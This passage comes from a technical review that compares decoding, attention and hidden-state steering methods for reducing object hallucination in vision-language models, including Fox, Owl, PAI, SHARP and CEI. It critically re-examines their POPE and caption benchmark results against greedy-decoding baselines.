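| Sampling with the plausibility rule only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding had the fewest false captions on every model. On the two newer models, the rule alone did better than VCD or SID, which both add subtraction to it, so the subtraction seems to have done harm. The results don't include how many real objects the captions mentioned, so some settings may simply have produced less detailed captions.

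For LLaVA-1.5, Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrast with Gaussian noise while keeping the plausibility rule. The noise had about the same average and spread as the real differences between the two runs. In the comparison with VCD, captions had a C_S of 51.4 percent with noise and 57.2 percent with VCD. In the comparison with SID, the figures were 51.5 percent with noise and 51.8 percent with SID. The noise therefore did at least as well as the contrast, although it contains no information about the image. It also did about two points better than the rule alone. There is no reason to expect random numbers to help, so differences of two points in this experiment are probably chance.

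Another of their tests is less convincing. They counted how often the contrast raised the logits of object words in the finished captions, and found that for every method and model, it raised the logits of false objects more often than it lowered them. But the contrast helped choose those words, so words it had raised were more likely to appear. Raising a word's logit also does not make the word more probable if the alternatives rise by more, so the test should have checked whether real objects gained more than false ones.

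Their data on the ten most likely candidates at each step allow a fairer comparison. On average, VCD and ICD changed the logits of real and false objects by nearly the same amount (within 0.1). SID favoured real objects by 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5, 0.34 in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.66 in InternVL3. SID's contrast therefore contains some information about which objects are real, but not enough to make its captions better than those from greedy decoding.

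### The 2026 variants against greedy decoding

Neither critique tested NoLan, CRoPS or Decoding by Perturbation. Ren and colleagues did not compare NoLan with greedy decoding, but Yin and colleagues' greedy results for the same model and questions provide a baseline. Each cell shows the percentage of "yes" answers for objects that were present, then for objects that were absent, calculated from the published scores.

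| LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 72.8 / 6.2 | 72.8 / 9.0 | 72.8 / 14.8 |
| NoLan-Plus | 76.1 / 2.1 | 76.1 / 4.9 | 76.3 / 9.1 |
| Greedy | 76.3 / 2.1 | 76.2 / 4.6 | 76.2 / 9.0 |

NoLan-Plus and greedy decoding perform almost identically, with accuracies less than a point apart in all six settings on GQA and A-OKVQA. The results come from two studies, but such close agreement is hard to attribute to chance.

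The formula can explain this even without a plausibility rule. If the text-only run has no strong preference between "Yes" and "No", then m_degraded is close to zero and m_adj is about (1 + α) m. With α = 1, a margin of 2 becomes 4, and the chance of sampling the less likely answer falls from 12 percent to 2 percent. Subtracting the text-only run then has the same effect as sampling less randomly from the first run.

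NoLan-Plus did more on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, raising accuracy in the random setting from 83.7 to 88.6 percent. The model found 84 percent of the objects present instead of 68 percent, but false "yes" answers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent. This is the shift towards "yes" that Yin and colleagues described, in a model that had been answering "no" too often. Adding a constant bias towards "yes" to every answer might have achieved the same result.

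Jia and colleagues used greedy decoding by default, so randomness should not explain their gains. Their baseline is odd, however. Their unmodified LLaVA-1.5 scored 71.7 percent on adversarial POPE and said "yes" to about 69 percent of the questions, whereas Yin and colleagues' greedy runs averaged 81 percent across the same three datasets and said "yes" about half the time. The intervention raised the score to 77.4 percent, still below that average. The two studies may have used different prompts or settings. Relative to its own baseline, the model did improve, since false "yes" answers fell from 47 to 35 percent and it missed almost no additional real objects. Comparing the intervention with a constant shift towards "no" would show how much of this improvement depends on the reworded prompts.

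The strongest surviving evidence comes from long captions. CRoPS lowered LLaVA-1.5's C_S to 39.5 percent, well below the 50.7 percent that Anand and colleagues measured with beam search and the 50.0 percent that Bendre and colleagues measured with greedy decoding. The comparison is reasonable because the two studies had similar sampling baselines, 57.0 and 57.4 percent. HalTrapper also lowered LLaVA-1.5's C_S relative to greedy decoding, perhaps because its list of suspected hallucinations gives the subtraction a specific target.

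There is less reason to expect such gains on newer models. CRoPS lowered Qwen2-VL's C_S by 6.3 points relative to nucleus sampling, while greedy decoding lowered Qwen2.5-VL's by 8.4 points relative to ordinary sampling, without a second run. The models and the kinds of sampling differ, so this doesn't prove that greedy decoding would match CRoPS on Qwen2-VL. CRoPS raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE by 2.2 points, also less than the 3.4 or 3.5 points Yin and colleagues gained on COCO by replacing sampling with greedy decoding.

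## Suppressing the attention heads that favour text

Contrastive decoding corrects word scores after the model has computed them, whereas attention methods act earlier, while the layers are still moving information between tokens. Some attention methods raise the weight of the image in every head. Others try to identify the heads that serve a text shortcut and change only those. Qian and colleagues rescaled such heads in AllPath, and *CausalLens* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts several heads according to their sensitivity. The selective approach depends on finding the right heads and changing them in a way that blocks the shortcut.

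### Boosting the image and penalising text

Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024) began *Paying More Attention to Image* with a test of what they call text inertia. They took captions in which three VLMs had named an object that wasn't in the image, then gave each model only its own words before that object, without the image. In a substantial share of cases, the model named the same object again. They also found that LLaVA paid little attention to the image, although 576 of the roughly 600 tokens in its prompt were image tokens.

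Their method, PAI, raises the scores of the image tokens before the softmax, for the token that the model is currently processing:

s̃_j = s_j + α |s_j| for every image token j

The strength α is 0.5 for LLaVA. In the first softmax example, the word "kettle" had a score of 2, a patch of countertop 1 and a patch of oven 0. PAI raises the countertop's score to 1.5, so its weight grows from 0.24 to 0.35 and the word's weight falls from 0.67 to 0.57. The oven patch gets no increase because its score is 0, and its weight falls from 0.09 to 0.08.

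The absolute value ensures that negative scores rise too, but it can also give the largest relative gains to patches that a head had almost ignored. Before the softmax divides by the total, the rule multiplies each image token's weight by e^(α|s|). The weight of a patch with a score of −4 is multiplied by 7.4, and that of a patch with a score of 1 by only 1.6. Liu and colleagues, however, wanted heads with low attention to the image to receive a smaller change.

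PAI skips the earliest layers and starts once an attention sink has formed. A sink is a token that draws a lot of attention but carries little meaning, usually the marker at the start of the sequence. According to Liu and colleagues, it appears when a head has surplus attention. PAI also includes a weak form of contrastive decoding, which multiplies the normal prediction by 1.1 and subtracts 0.1 times the text-only prediction.

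OPERA, another method from 2024, penalises over-reliance on text during beam search. It lowers the score of any candidate caption whose new words attend heavily to one earlier word, a pattern that often accompanies hallucinations. If the pattern persists, OPERA goes back and chooses a different word.

### Whether false objects receive less image attention

PAI makes most sense if models hallucinate because they attend too little to the image. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, tested this explanation in LLaVA-1.5 with 1,000 faithful and 1,000 hallucinated samples. They averaged the share of attention on the image over all heads and layers, first at the latest token and then over the latest 32 text tokens. On both measures, the two groups overlapped heavily, and the hallucinated samples did not have significantly less image attention.

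This agrees with *Same Attention, Different Truths*, which extends its own comparison from LLaVA-1.5-7B to a larger LLaVA, Shikra-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

Other results suggest the opposite, including those of the image-attention detector that Hoang-Xuan and colleagues compared with PAS. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also uses image attention to detect false objects, but notes that its measure may work less well for models such as Shikra, which attend heavily to the image in nearly all layers.

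These findings are compatible if the useful differences occur in particular heads or layers. An average over 1,024 heads can stay the same while some heads attend more to the image and others less. Zohrabi and colleagues showed that position can also distort such averages, and Yu and colleagues do not describe matching their samples by position.

Increasing attention to the image might lower the probability of false objects even if they receive as much image attention as real ones, which would make image attention a poor way to detect them. *AdaVBoost* (2026) keeps PAI's basic idea but varies the boost for each token according to its estimated hallucination risk.

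### How Fox scores attention heads

Yu and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in certain heads at certain moments, and they built a method called Fox to find them. Fox examines attention from the last token of the prompt, where the model combines the image and text before answering, and from the word the model has just written.

For each head, Fox first measures how much attention goes to the system instructions:

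m_sys = (1/|Q|) Σ_{q∈Q} Σ_{k∈system} A(q, k)

Q is the set of the two tokens, and A(q, k) is the attention that token q gives to token k. Fox then measures how widely the head spreads its attention over the image:

H_vis = −(1/|Q|) Σ_{q∈Q} Σ_{j∈image} Â(q, j) log Â(q, j)

Â is the attention to image tokens, rescaled so that it sums to one over the image. This quantity is an entropy. It is zero when all the image attention falls on one patch and reaches its maximum, about 6.4, when a head spreads it evenly over 576 patches. The risk score is the product of the two:

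S = m_sys × H_vis

Suppose a head gives 60 percent of its attention to the system instructions. If it spreads its image attention over the whole kitchen, the entropy is 6.4 and the score is 0.6 × 6.4, or 3.8. If it divides that attention equally among six patches of oven, the entropy is 1.8 and the score is 1.1. Fox rates the head as riskier in the first case, because it attends to the instructions and to nothing in particular in the image.

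Both parts of the score can mislead. Wide attention is not always a failure, because a head might need to attend to the whole image to establish that a kitchen has no kettle. The "system" tokens include everything before the image, even the first token, where attention sinks form. A high m_sys may therefore mean that a head is idle, not that it is carrying expectations from the instructions to the answer. Leaving the first token out of the sum would help distinguish the two.

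### What the AUC of 0.818 measures

To check the risk score, Yu and colleagues combined the scores of 32 heads into one number for each sample. This number separated hallucinated from faithful samples with an AUROC of 0.818.

The figure gives only limited support to Fox's selection rule. Yu and colleagues chose the 32 heads and their weights using the labels of the same samples on which they calculated the AUC, which tends to inflate the AUC. The weights could also be negative, so a high risk score in some heads could count as a sign that the sample was faithful. Fox doesn't have these weights when it runs, so it suppresses the heads with the highest scores whether those scores are associated with errors or with faithful samples.

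The entropy term adds little by this measure. Attention to the system tokens alone, combined over all heads, had an AUC of 0.823. The product of attention and entropy over all heads had an AUC of 0.785, and limiting it to the best 32 heads brought it back up to 0.818. (The two calculations also scale the heads differently, so they are not a perfect comparison.)

Fox detects errors best in the deeper layers, where entropy separates the two groups most clearly, but changing heads there did little to prevent hallucinations. For LLaVA-1.5, Yu and colleagues chose layers 2 to 13 instead. In each of these layers, Fox changes the highest-scoring 45 percent of heads, or 15 of 32. In total, it changes about 180 of the model's 1,024 heads, compared with the 20 that AllPath silences for short answers.

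### Subtracting a constant from the attention scores

Fox runs the model twice for each new word. The first run is normal. In the second, it subtracts a large constant γ from the attention scores L of the selected heads, at the two tokens it examined:

L̃ = Π(L − γ)

Π stands for rounding to the model's number format. Rounding matters because subtracting the same amount from every score does not otherwise affect the softmax:

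e^(s_i − γ) / Σ_j e^(s_j − γ) = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

The factor e^(−γ) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the computer's limited precision to erase differences between the scores.

Half precision, a common format for running these models, stores each number in 16 bits. The gaps between the numbers it can represent grow with their size, from 0.5 just below 1,000 to 8 around 10,000. Yu and colleagues describe γ as large but don't give its value, so the table shows the effect of two assumed values on the scores from the softmax example.

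| γ | Scores after rounding | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 1,000 | −998, −999, −1,000 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 10,000 | −10,000, −10,000, −10,000 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

With γ = 1,000, nothing changes. With γ = 10,000, all three scores round to the same number, and the head gives every token equal weight, so its output is the average of the values of all the tokens available to it. Since about 96 percent of the tokens in LLaVA's prompt are image tokens, this average is mostly a blurred summary of the whole photograph. That could weaken the influence of the instructions, but it would not direct the model to any particular object.

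Subtracting 10,000 from a higher score, such as 5, gives −9,995, which rounds to −9,992, eight units above the others. In a head with one token at a score of 5 and 600 tokens at 0, the higher-scoring token has 20 percent of the attention before the subtraction and 83 percent after it. Yu and colleagues present it as an advantage that strong peaks survive, because this preserves important connections. But if the peak is the attention sink at the start of the instructions, the subtraction would strengthen the connection that Fox is supposed to weaken. A γ above about 65,500 would push every score beyond the range of the format and leave the softmax undefined.

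The published examples do not fit equal weights, which would spread attention as widely as possible. In four heads that Yu and colleagues illustrate, attention to the system tokens falls and attention over the image becomes more concentrated after the change. Their appendix also describes the step as driving "unreliable links" towards zero probability. The software may therefore lower only some of the scores, such as those of the system tokens, which would be almost the same as an ordinary knock-out. Publishing the attention weights from the altered run, with the value of γ, would show whether it does.

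### The gated mix of the two runs

Using the altered run alone made captions repetitive and less detailed, so Fox mixes it with the normal one. It first narrows the candidate words by applying the plausibility rule, with β = 0.1, to the normal run. On the remaining candidates it calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence d between the two runs, then combines the logits:

z_final = z_normal + λ z_altered

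λ = 2 if d < 0.2, and λ = d otherwise

With natural logarithms, d cannot exceed 0.69. The altered run therefore has a weight of 2 when the runs broadly agree and less than 1 when they clearly disagree. Yu and colleagues argue that this protects fluency, since a large disagreement may mean that the intervention has removed context the model needs. But the altered run could correct the normal one only when the two disagree.

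These invented cases, for a question with two possible answers, show how the rule works.

| "Yes" in normal run (%) | "Yes" in altered run (%) | d | λ | "Yes" after mixing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 2 | 98 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.19 | 2 | 20 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 80 |
| 95 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 19 |

In the first case, the two runs agree, so mixing them only makes the model more confident. In the second, they favour opposite answers, but d stays just below the threshold, so the model gives the altered run's answer. In the third, the runs disagree more sharply and d exceeds the threshold, so the model keeps its normal answer.

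The last row shows a gap in the rule. When the normal run gives "yes" a probability of 95 percent, "no" is less than a tenth as probable, so it is no longer a candidate. With only one candidate, the runs cannot differ, so d is zero and the altered run gets its full weight despite the conflict. This follows from the published formula, but the software may handle the case differently.

In an ablation on POPE, Yu and colleagues replaced the weight of 2 with zero, so the altered run could affect the answer only where d reached the threshold. LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy was then 81.8 percent, compared with 81.5 percent for ordinary sampling and 86.0 percent for the full method. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from cases below the threshold. Presumably the two runs agreed in many of these cases, and mixing them made sampling less random, much as the plausibility rule does in contrastive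 decoding.

### Fox's results

Yu and colleagues tested Fox on three models. They used nucleus sampling except with OPERA, which requires beam search. Each cell gives POPE accuracy in percent, first for OPERA and then for Fox.

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.3 / 89.3 | 86.8 / 86.7 | 81.1 / 81.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 89.7 / 89.8 | 83.1 / 83.4 | 81.6 / 80.6 |
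| Shikra | 83.7 / 85.0 | 83.3 / 82.3 | 79.4 / 78.8 |

OPERA did better in four of the nine cells, including two of the three adversarial ones, but Fox was faster. It took about 1.0 seconds to generate ten tokens, compared with 2.6 seconds for OPERA and 0.4 seconds for ordinary sampling.

The appendix repeats the LLaVA-1.5 tests with greedy decoding, which removes any benefit from less random sampling. Without any intervention, switching from sampling to greedy decoding raised average POPE accuracy from 81.5 to 84.8 percent. Fox with greedy decoding reached 86.3 percent, so Fox itself added about 1.5 points. The last two columns here come from the published accuracy and F1.

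| POPE setting | Accuracy (%), greedy → Fox | Present objects given a "yes" (%) | Absent objects given a "yes" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.3 → 89.4 | 89 → 84 | 10 → 5 |
| Popular | 85.9 → 87.1 | 89 → 84 | 17 → 9 |
| Adversarial | 79.1 → 82.4 | 89 → 84 | 31 → 19 |

Unlike VCD, Fox reduced false "yes" answers. It also made the model miss more real objects, so part of the improvement may be a general shift towards "no". In Yin and colleagues' tests, unmodified LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding scored 83.6 percent on adversarial COCO questions, slightly more than Fox, but in a setup where the model said "yes" less often to begin with. Adding a constant to the logit of "No" would show how much of Fox's gain is possible without changing attention.

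Captions provide better evidence. With greedy decoding, Fox lowered C_S from 50.9 to 42.6 percent and C_I from 15.4 to 12.2 percent. SID, the next best method, reached a C_S of 48.0 percent. With sampling, Fox lowered C_S by 11 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 14 for InstructBLIP, but by only 4 for Shikra.

Some of this may come from shorter captions that mention fewer objects. In one published example, the sampled caption of a woman on a bench has about 120 words and mentions potted plants, a handbag, cars and a truck. Fox's caption has about 70 words and mentions none of these. But when GPT-4V graded captions of 50 images, it gave Fox higher marks than ordinary LLaVA-1.5 for both correctness (7.0 against 5.9 out of 10) and detail (6.2 against 5.8).

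Results on MME-Hall were mixed. LLaVA-1.5 scored 613 with Fox and 600 with SID, a gap that about three corrected answers could explain. Shikra's total rose from 430 to 447, but its object-position score fell from 78 to 63.

Yu and colleagues also applied the intervention to the same number of randomly chosen heads, a control missing from AllPath. Fox's choice of heads gave higher average accuracy and F1 on POPE for every number of heads they tried. They present the differences only in a chart, but the result suggests that the choice of heads matters. It doesn't show that the chosen heads carried a shortcut from the instructions, since heads with a large attention sink may respond differently to the intervention.

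All three models date from 2023. Newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL already tend to answer "no" on POPE, so a method that makes "yes" less likely could lower their accuracy.

### Owl's two opposite paths

Yu also led the work on an earlier method, Owl, which *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. Owl rests on the assumption that Fox rejects, namely that the balance of attention between image and text distinguishes false words from true ones. It calculates a ratio in each layer:

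ratio = average attention per image token / average attention per text token

The text tokens in this ratio are those of the question and the answer so far. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the ratio is 1 regardless of caption length, so it avoids the simplest effect of length on the Prelim Attention Score. In LLaVA-1.5, hallucinated words tended to have lower ratios than real ones. This does not directly contradict the Fox data, because the ratio excludes attention to the system instructions and is calculated separately for each layer, whereas the Fox comparison averaged total image attention over all layers.

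Owl then runs the model along two paths. One raises the image scores and lowers the text scores, using PAI's formula with opposite signs. The other does the reverse, to provoke hallucinations. Owl combines them by contrast:

log p_adj = (1 + λ) log p_image − λ log p_text

Here λ is 0.2, p_image comes from the path that favours the image, and p_text comes from the path that favours text. If the image path gives "sink" and "kettle" equal probability and the text path makes "kettle" ten times as likely as "sink", the contrast makes "sink" about 1.6 times as likely as "kettle". Most of the method's effect must therefore come from the change in attention within the image path, with a smaller contribution from the subtraction.

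The strength of both paths is supposed to increase when the ratio in a layer falls below a threshold, which comes from 2,000 hallucinated samples. As printed, the formula does the opposite. It adds

T × (ratio − threshold) / threshold

to the strength, which is negative whenever the ratio is below the threshold. With T = 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.25, the image strength for LLaVA-1.5 would drop from 0.4 to 0.3. The sign is probably a misprint, since the accompanying text describes an increase.

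The Fox experiments don't include PAI or Owl, but the Owl experiments include PAI and OPERA. The next table compares LLaVA-1.5's caption results from the two studies. The lengths come from the Owl study.

| Method | C_S in the Owl study (%) | Caption length | C_S in the Fox study (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 47.4 | 109 | 50.9 |
| OPERA | 42.2 | 90 | 49.0 |
| PAI | 31.8 | 85 | – |
| Owl | 26.2 | 98 | – |
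| Fox, greedy | – | – | 42.6 |

PAI lowered C_S by a third relative to greedy decoding, and Owl lowered it by 45 percent. Fox lowered it by 16 percent in its own study. The studies are not fully comparable, since OPERA's score differs by seven points between them. Still, these results are not evidence that selecting risky heads works better than simply raising attention to the image.

PAI's captions were about a fifth shorter than those from greedy decoding, which probably explains part of its advantage. A similar trade-off appeared more generally in the Owl experiments, where raising image attention reduced hallucinations but shortened the output, and raising text attention did the reverse. Zheng and colleagues also observed that PAI made captions repetitive. In one description of a harbour, the model repeatedly mentioned the docked boats in consecutive sentences.

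The Owl figures are the best of 20 runs for each method, which favours methods whose results vary. If a method's C_S had a standard deviation of two points between runs, the best of 20 would typically be almost four points below its average. Greedy decoding gives the same output every time, so it gains nothing from repeated runs.

Owl's POPE results look less reliable. On LLaVA-1.5, Owl, PAI, OPERA and VCD all scored higher in the adversarial setting than in the random one, although the adversarial questions are designed to be harder. OPERA's adversarial score was 90.1 percent, compared with 81.1 percent for the same model and setting in the Fox study. Owl was also tested on MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, which are from 2023 as well.

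## Steering hidden states and training on what they show

Attention methods change where a head gets its information, while steering changes the resulting hidden states by adding or removing a fixed direction as the model runs. Researchers estimate the direction from examples of grounded and ungrounded output, so they don't need to know which heads carry a shortcut. They can also use hidden states to choose which answers a model should learn from, then run the trained model without any intervention.

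### Finding a direction and using it

To find a direction, researchers run the model on examples of both kinds and record one hidden state for each, at the same layer. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(h, grounded) − mean(h, ungrounded)

Let v̂ be this direction scaled to a length of one. The first way to use it is to add it, with strength α:

h′ = h + α v̂

The second is to project it out, which removes the part of the hidden state that lies along v̂:

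h′ = h − α (v̂ · h) v̂

Addition moves every hidden state by the same amount, while projection changes each state by an amount that depends on its component along the direction. Setting α = 1 in projection removes that component completely.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one for the evidence of a kettle in the photograph and one for the expectation of a kettle from text. Suppose its average were (4, 1) when the model mentions a real kettle and (1, 5) when it makes one up. The difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, so the unit vector v̂ is (0.6, −0.8).

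| | Real kettle | Invented kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Original average | (4, 1) | (1, 5) |
| After adding 2v̂ | (5.2, −0.6) | (2.2, 3.4) |
| After projecting out v̂ | (3.04, 2.28) | (3.04, 2.28) |

Projection lowers the invented kettle's expectation from 5 to 2.28, but it also lowers the real kettle's visual evidence from 4 to 3.04. The two averages become identical, so later layers can no longer use the difference between them to separate a real kettle from an invented one. Projecting out the whole difference between two averages always makes them identical. Addition keeps this difference but raises the invented kettle's visual evidence from 1 to 2.2, even though the photograph has not changed.

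### SHARP: separate directions for two causes

*SHARP* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adds directions to hidden states, as Treble Counterfactual VLMs does. It estimates one direction for reliance on priors and another for prompts that contradict the image. The examples come from HaloQuest, a set of questions designed to provoke hallucinations. The first direction uses 1,590 questions that the image alone cannot answer, and the second uses 3,002 questions with a false premise, such as asking about the colour of a kettle that isn't there. GPT-4o-mini labelled each model's answers correct or incorrect by comparing them with reference answers.

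For each cause, the direction is the average hidden state before correct answers minus the average before incorrect ones, at the last token of the prompt. SHARP adds a mixture of the two at layer 10:

h′ = h + α [β v_prior + (1 − β) v_conflict]

The strength α is 5, and β sets the balance between the two directions.

Classifiers could separate correct from incorrect answers within each cause, and the separation levelled off around layers 10 to 15. They could also tell the two kinds of hallucination apart, but this is weaker evidence of separate causes. Each cause had its own type of question, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the question type alone. Once β is fixed, SHARP adds the same combined vector for every prompt, so it doesn't identify the cause when it runs either.

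The table compares ordinary sampling with SHARP. The share of absent objects that received a "yes" comes from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Adversarial POPE accuracy (%) | Absent objects given a "yes" (%) | C_S (%) | Real objects mentioned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 75.8 → 76.8 | 35 → 33 | 52.8 → 34.8 | 77.3 → 59.7 |
| Qwen-VL | 82.1 → 83.9 | 8 → 6 | 2.8 → 0.8 | 31.0 → 32.4 |
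| LLaVA-NeXT | 79.5 → 82.8 | 14 → 17 | 35.8 → 31.8 | 59.5 → 61.5 |

LLaVA-1.5 had the largest drop in C_S, but its captions also mentioned almost a quarter fewer real objects. Wu and colleagues nevertheless state that SHARP preserves output quality. LLaVA-1.5 did better on AMBER, where the share of its responses with hallucinations fell from 51.0 to 39.2 percent and it mentioned slightly more real objects. Qwen-VL's captions averaged about five words, which gave them few chances to include errors even without SHARP.

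SHARP's gains on POPE are measured against sampling. In the adversarial setting, LLaVA-1.5 with SHARP scored about seven points lower than the unmodified model did with greedy decoding in Yin and colleagues' tests.

### Removing directions for obvious and elusive errors

Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, used projection and sorted errors by how easily people notice them. They showed 40 volunteers images with short descriptions, some containing one wrong word, and gave them 15 seconds to find it. Five people judged each item, which produced 4,470 responses. An error counted as obvious if at least four of the five found it. It counted as elusive if at most two did, or if three did but the median response took more than 12 seconds. In one elusive case, the description wrongly said a boat was made of wood. Only one of the five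 caught this, and the median response time was 2.3 seconds.

The final dataset had 351 obvious errors, 219 elusive ones and 689 correct descriptions. For each type of error, the researchers calculated candidate directions at many layers and prompt positions. They kept the one whose removal reduced errors most on validation data while changing the answers about correct descriptions least. They then projected that direction out of every layer.

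The models were asked whether a description matched its image and could answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". A hallucination here means accepting a false description, which is a narrower failure than inventing one. The table shows the percentage-point change in the average probability of this mistake.

| Model | Obvious errors, obvious direction removed | Obvious errors, elusive direction removed | Elusive errors, obvious direction removed | Elusive errors, elusive direction removed |
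|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | −32.1 | −19.6 | −25.0 | −16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −8.1 | −17.4 | −4.8 | −15.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | −35.3 | −17.5 | −26.6 | −19.4 |

Pang and colleagues conclude that each direction works best on its own type of error. At these settings, however, in each of the three models, one direction worked better on both types. Their conclusion holds only in a relative sense, in that the elusive direction reduces elusive errors more when both directions reduce obvious errors equally.

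Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved mostly by shifting from wrong answers to "Uncertain". On obvious errors, its probability of answering wrongly fell by 32 points, of which 26 went to "Uncertain" and 6 to the correct answer. In the two larger models, nearly all of the lost probability went to the correct answer. These test subsets contained only false descriptions, so a general shift towards "No" would also have raised the scores. The selection rule limits such a shift but does not rule it out.

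### CausalLens: a correction from the current input

SHARP applies the same vector to every image, whereas CausalLens computes a separate correction for each input, in a single run. Each attention head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, which lets Ji and colleagues split it into contributions from the system instructions, the image and the remaining text. They then score each head's visual sensitivity by the variance of its attention. A head that concentrates on a few patches scores higher than one that attends to everything equally, similar to Fox's entropy measure.

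In layers 10 to 20, CausalLens strengthens the image's contribution in the sensitive heads and subtracts the contribution of the system instructions. A further correction preserves the change when the layer merges its heads. Ji and colleagues subtract the system instructions because these attract more than 60 percent of the attention, mostly as attention sinks. They don't subtract the question, because the model needs it to follow the user's request. As a result, any shortcut that starts from the word "kettle" in the question also remains.

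On POPE's popular COCO questions, Qwen2-VL-7B reached 88.9 percent accuracy with CausalLens and 88.1 percent with VAF, the method from the ClearSight study. LLaVA-1.5's MME score for reading text in images rose from 120 to 137.5. GPT-4V's ratings of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, on a ten-point scale, rose from 3.8 to 4.4 for accuracy and from 4.2 to 5.2 for detail.

Ji and colleagues' comparison of layers only slightly supports their argument that visual information passes into text in the middle layers. LLaVA-1.5's F1 on adversarial POPE was 85.2 when they changed the middle 30 percent of layers, 84.7 for the first 30 percent and 84.9 for the last.

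### Context Embedding Injection: holding on to an early summary

As a caption grows, the model's own words can displace the image. Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, counter this by storing a hidden state from before the first word. This state, c, comes from the final layer at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to choose how to begin. At each later step, their method, Context Embedding Injection (CEI), blends it into the current hidden state at layer 10:

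h′ = (1 − α) h + α c

In InstructBLIP's captions, c was more similar to the words for objects in the image than to the words for objects that weren't there. The model computes c before it writes the caption, so c cannot contain errors from the caption, but it summarises the prompt as well as the image. If a user asks "What colour is the kettle?", c may include the assumption that there is a kettle. CEI is therefore better suited to reducing drift in long answers than to handling misleading questions.

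The static version keeps α constant. The dynamic version raises it when the model seems unsure. Fazli and colleagues convert the hidden state at every layer into word probabilities and measure how much probability each layer already gives to the final top candidates. The average over layers, M, tends to be higher for real objects than for false ones, which means that the model settles on real objects in earlier layers. The strength is

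α = α_max cos(πM / 2β) if M is below β, and 0 otherwise

(The printed formula takes the smaller of the cosine term and zero, which could never give a positive strength. CEI presumably used the larger.) For InstructBLIP, α_max is 0.4 and β is 0.7. In one caption, M was 0.11 at the word "There", which gives a strength of about 0.39. CEI replaced "There" with "The", and the caption no longer included an invented object. HalTrapper used almost the same opening, "There is also", to make models invent objects.

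| Model | C_S (%), unmodified | Static CEI | Dynamic CEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 55.2 | 35.2 | 34.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 55.6 | 32.4 | 32.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 33.0 | 26.0 | 26.4 |

The dynamic version needs a second run for every word, while the static one needs only one extra run for the whole answer. They perform almost equally well, so the early summary seems to matter much more than the measure of uncertainty. On AMBER, dynamic CEI lowered LLaVA-1.5's share of responses with hallucinations from 48.1 to 25.0 percent and its share of real objects mentioned from 50.4 to 48.1 percent.

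### When a push towards the image backfires

Several methods, including PAI, LIME and CausalLens, assume that models hallucinate because they neglect the image. Wu, Zhang and Song (2026) test this assumption in *Rethinking Visual Neglect*. (This Wu is not the first author of SHARP.) They point out that the image competes with both the knowledge stored in the weights and the text in the context. A model may hallucinate a kettle because kitchens usually have one or because an inventory in the context lists one, and "rely more on the image" means something different in each case.

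Their method, Context-Preference Activation Steering (CAS), has a direction for each competitor. They estimated both from 161 generated images that force a choice:

- For image against stored knowledge, they used 51 pictures that violate common sense, such as a blue banana. One answer follows the picture and the other follows what bananas usually look like.
- For image against text, they used 110 pictures of ordinary things with a contradictory prompt. If one example shows an apple and the prompt says orange, another shows an orange and the prompt says apple. A model that simply favours the word "apple" will follow the image in one case and the text in the other, so this bias cancels out.

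For each example they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer from the image:

pref = (logit of the image's answer) − (logit of the competing answer)

Instead of comparing two averages, they fitted a linear formula that predicts this preference from the output h of the feed-forward network in each layer:

pref ≈ w · h + b

The fitted weights w are the direction. Adding w should push the model towards the image, and subtracting it should push the model towards the competitor. CAS does this in layers 11 to 14:

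h′ = h + γ (α v_knowledge + β v_text)

α and β can each be positive or negative. In captions, γ grows with the share of false objects that the unmodified model tends to produce at that position, so the push is stronger where errors are more common.

Wu and colleagues first tested each direction alone on detailed captions of 500 COCO images, with γ fixed at 1 and greedy decoding. The table gives C_S in percent for a push of strength 1.

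| Model | Unmodified | Towards the image, against text | Towards text | Towards the image, against stored knowledge | Towards stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.6 | 36.6 | 67.8 | 53.0 | 48.2 |
| Shikra | 61.0 | 55.2 | 65.8 | 64.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen-VL | 50.8 | 53.8 | 41.0 | 48.2 | 50.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 52.6 | 49.4 | 38.4 | 58.6 | 40.0 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra hallucinated less when steering favoured the image over the text. Qwen-VL hallucinated less when steering favoured the text, which lowered its C_S to 21.0 percent at strength 2. InstructBLIP hallucinated less with steering in either direction, but improved more when steered towards the text. On the other axis, steering towards stored knowledge worked better than steering towards the image for every model except Qwen-VL.

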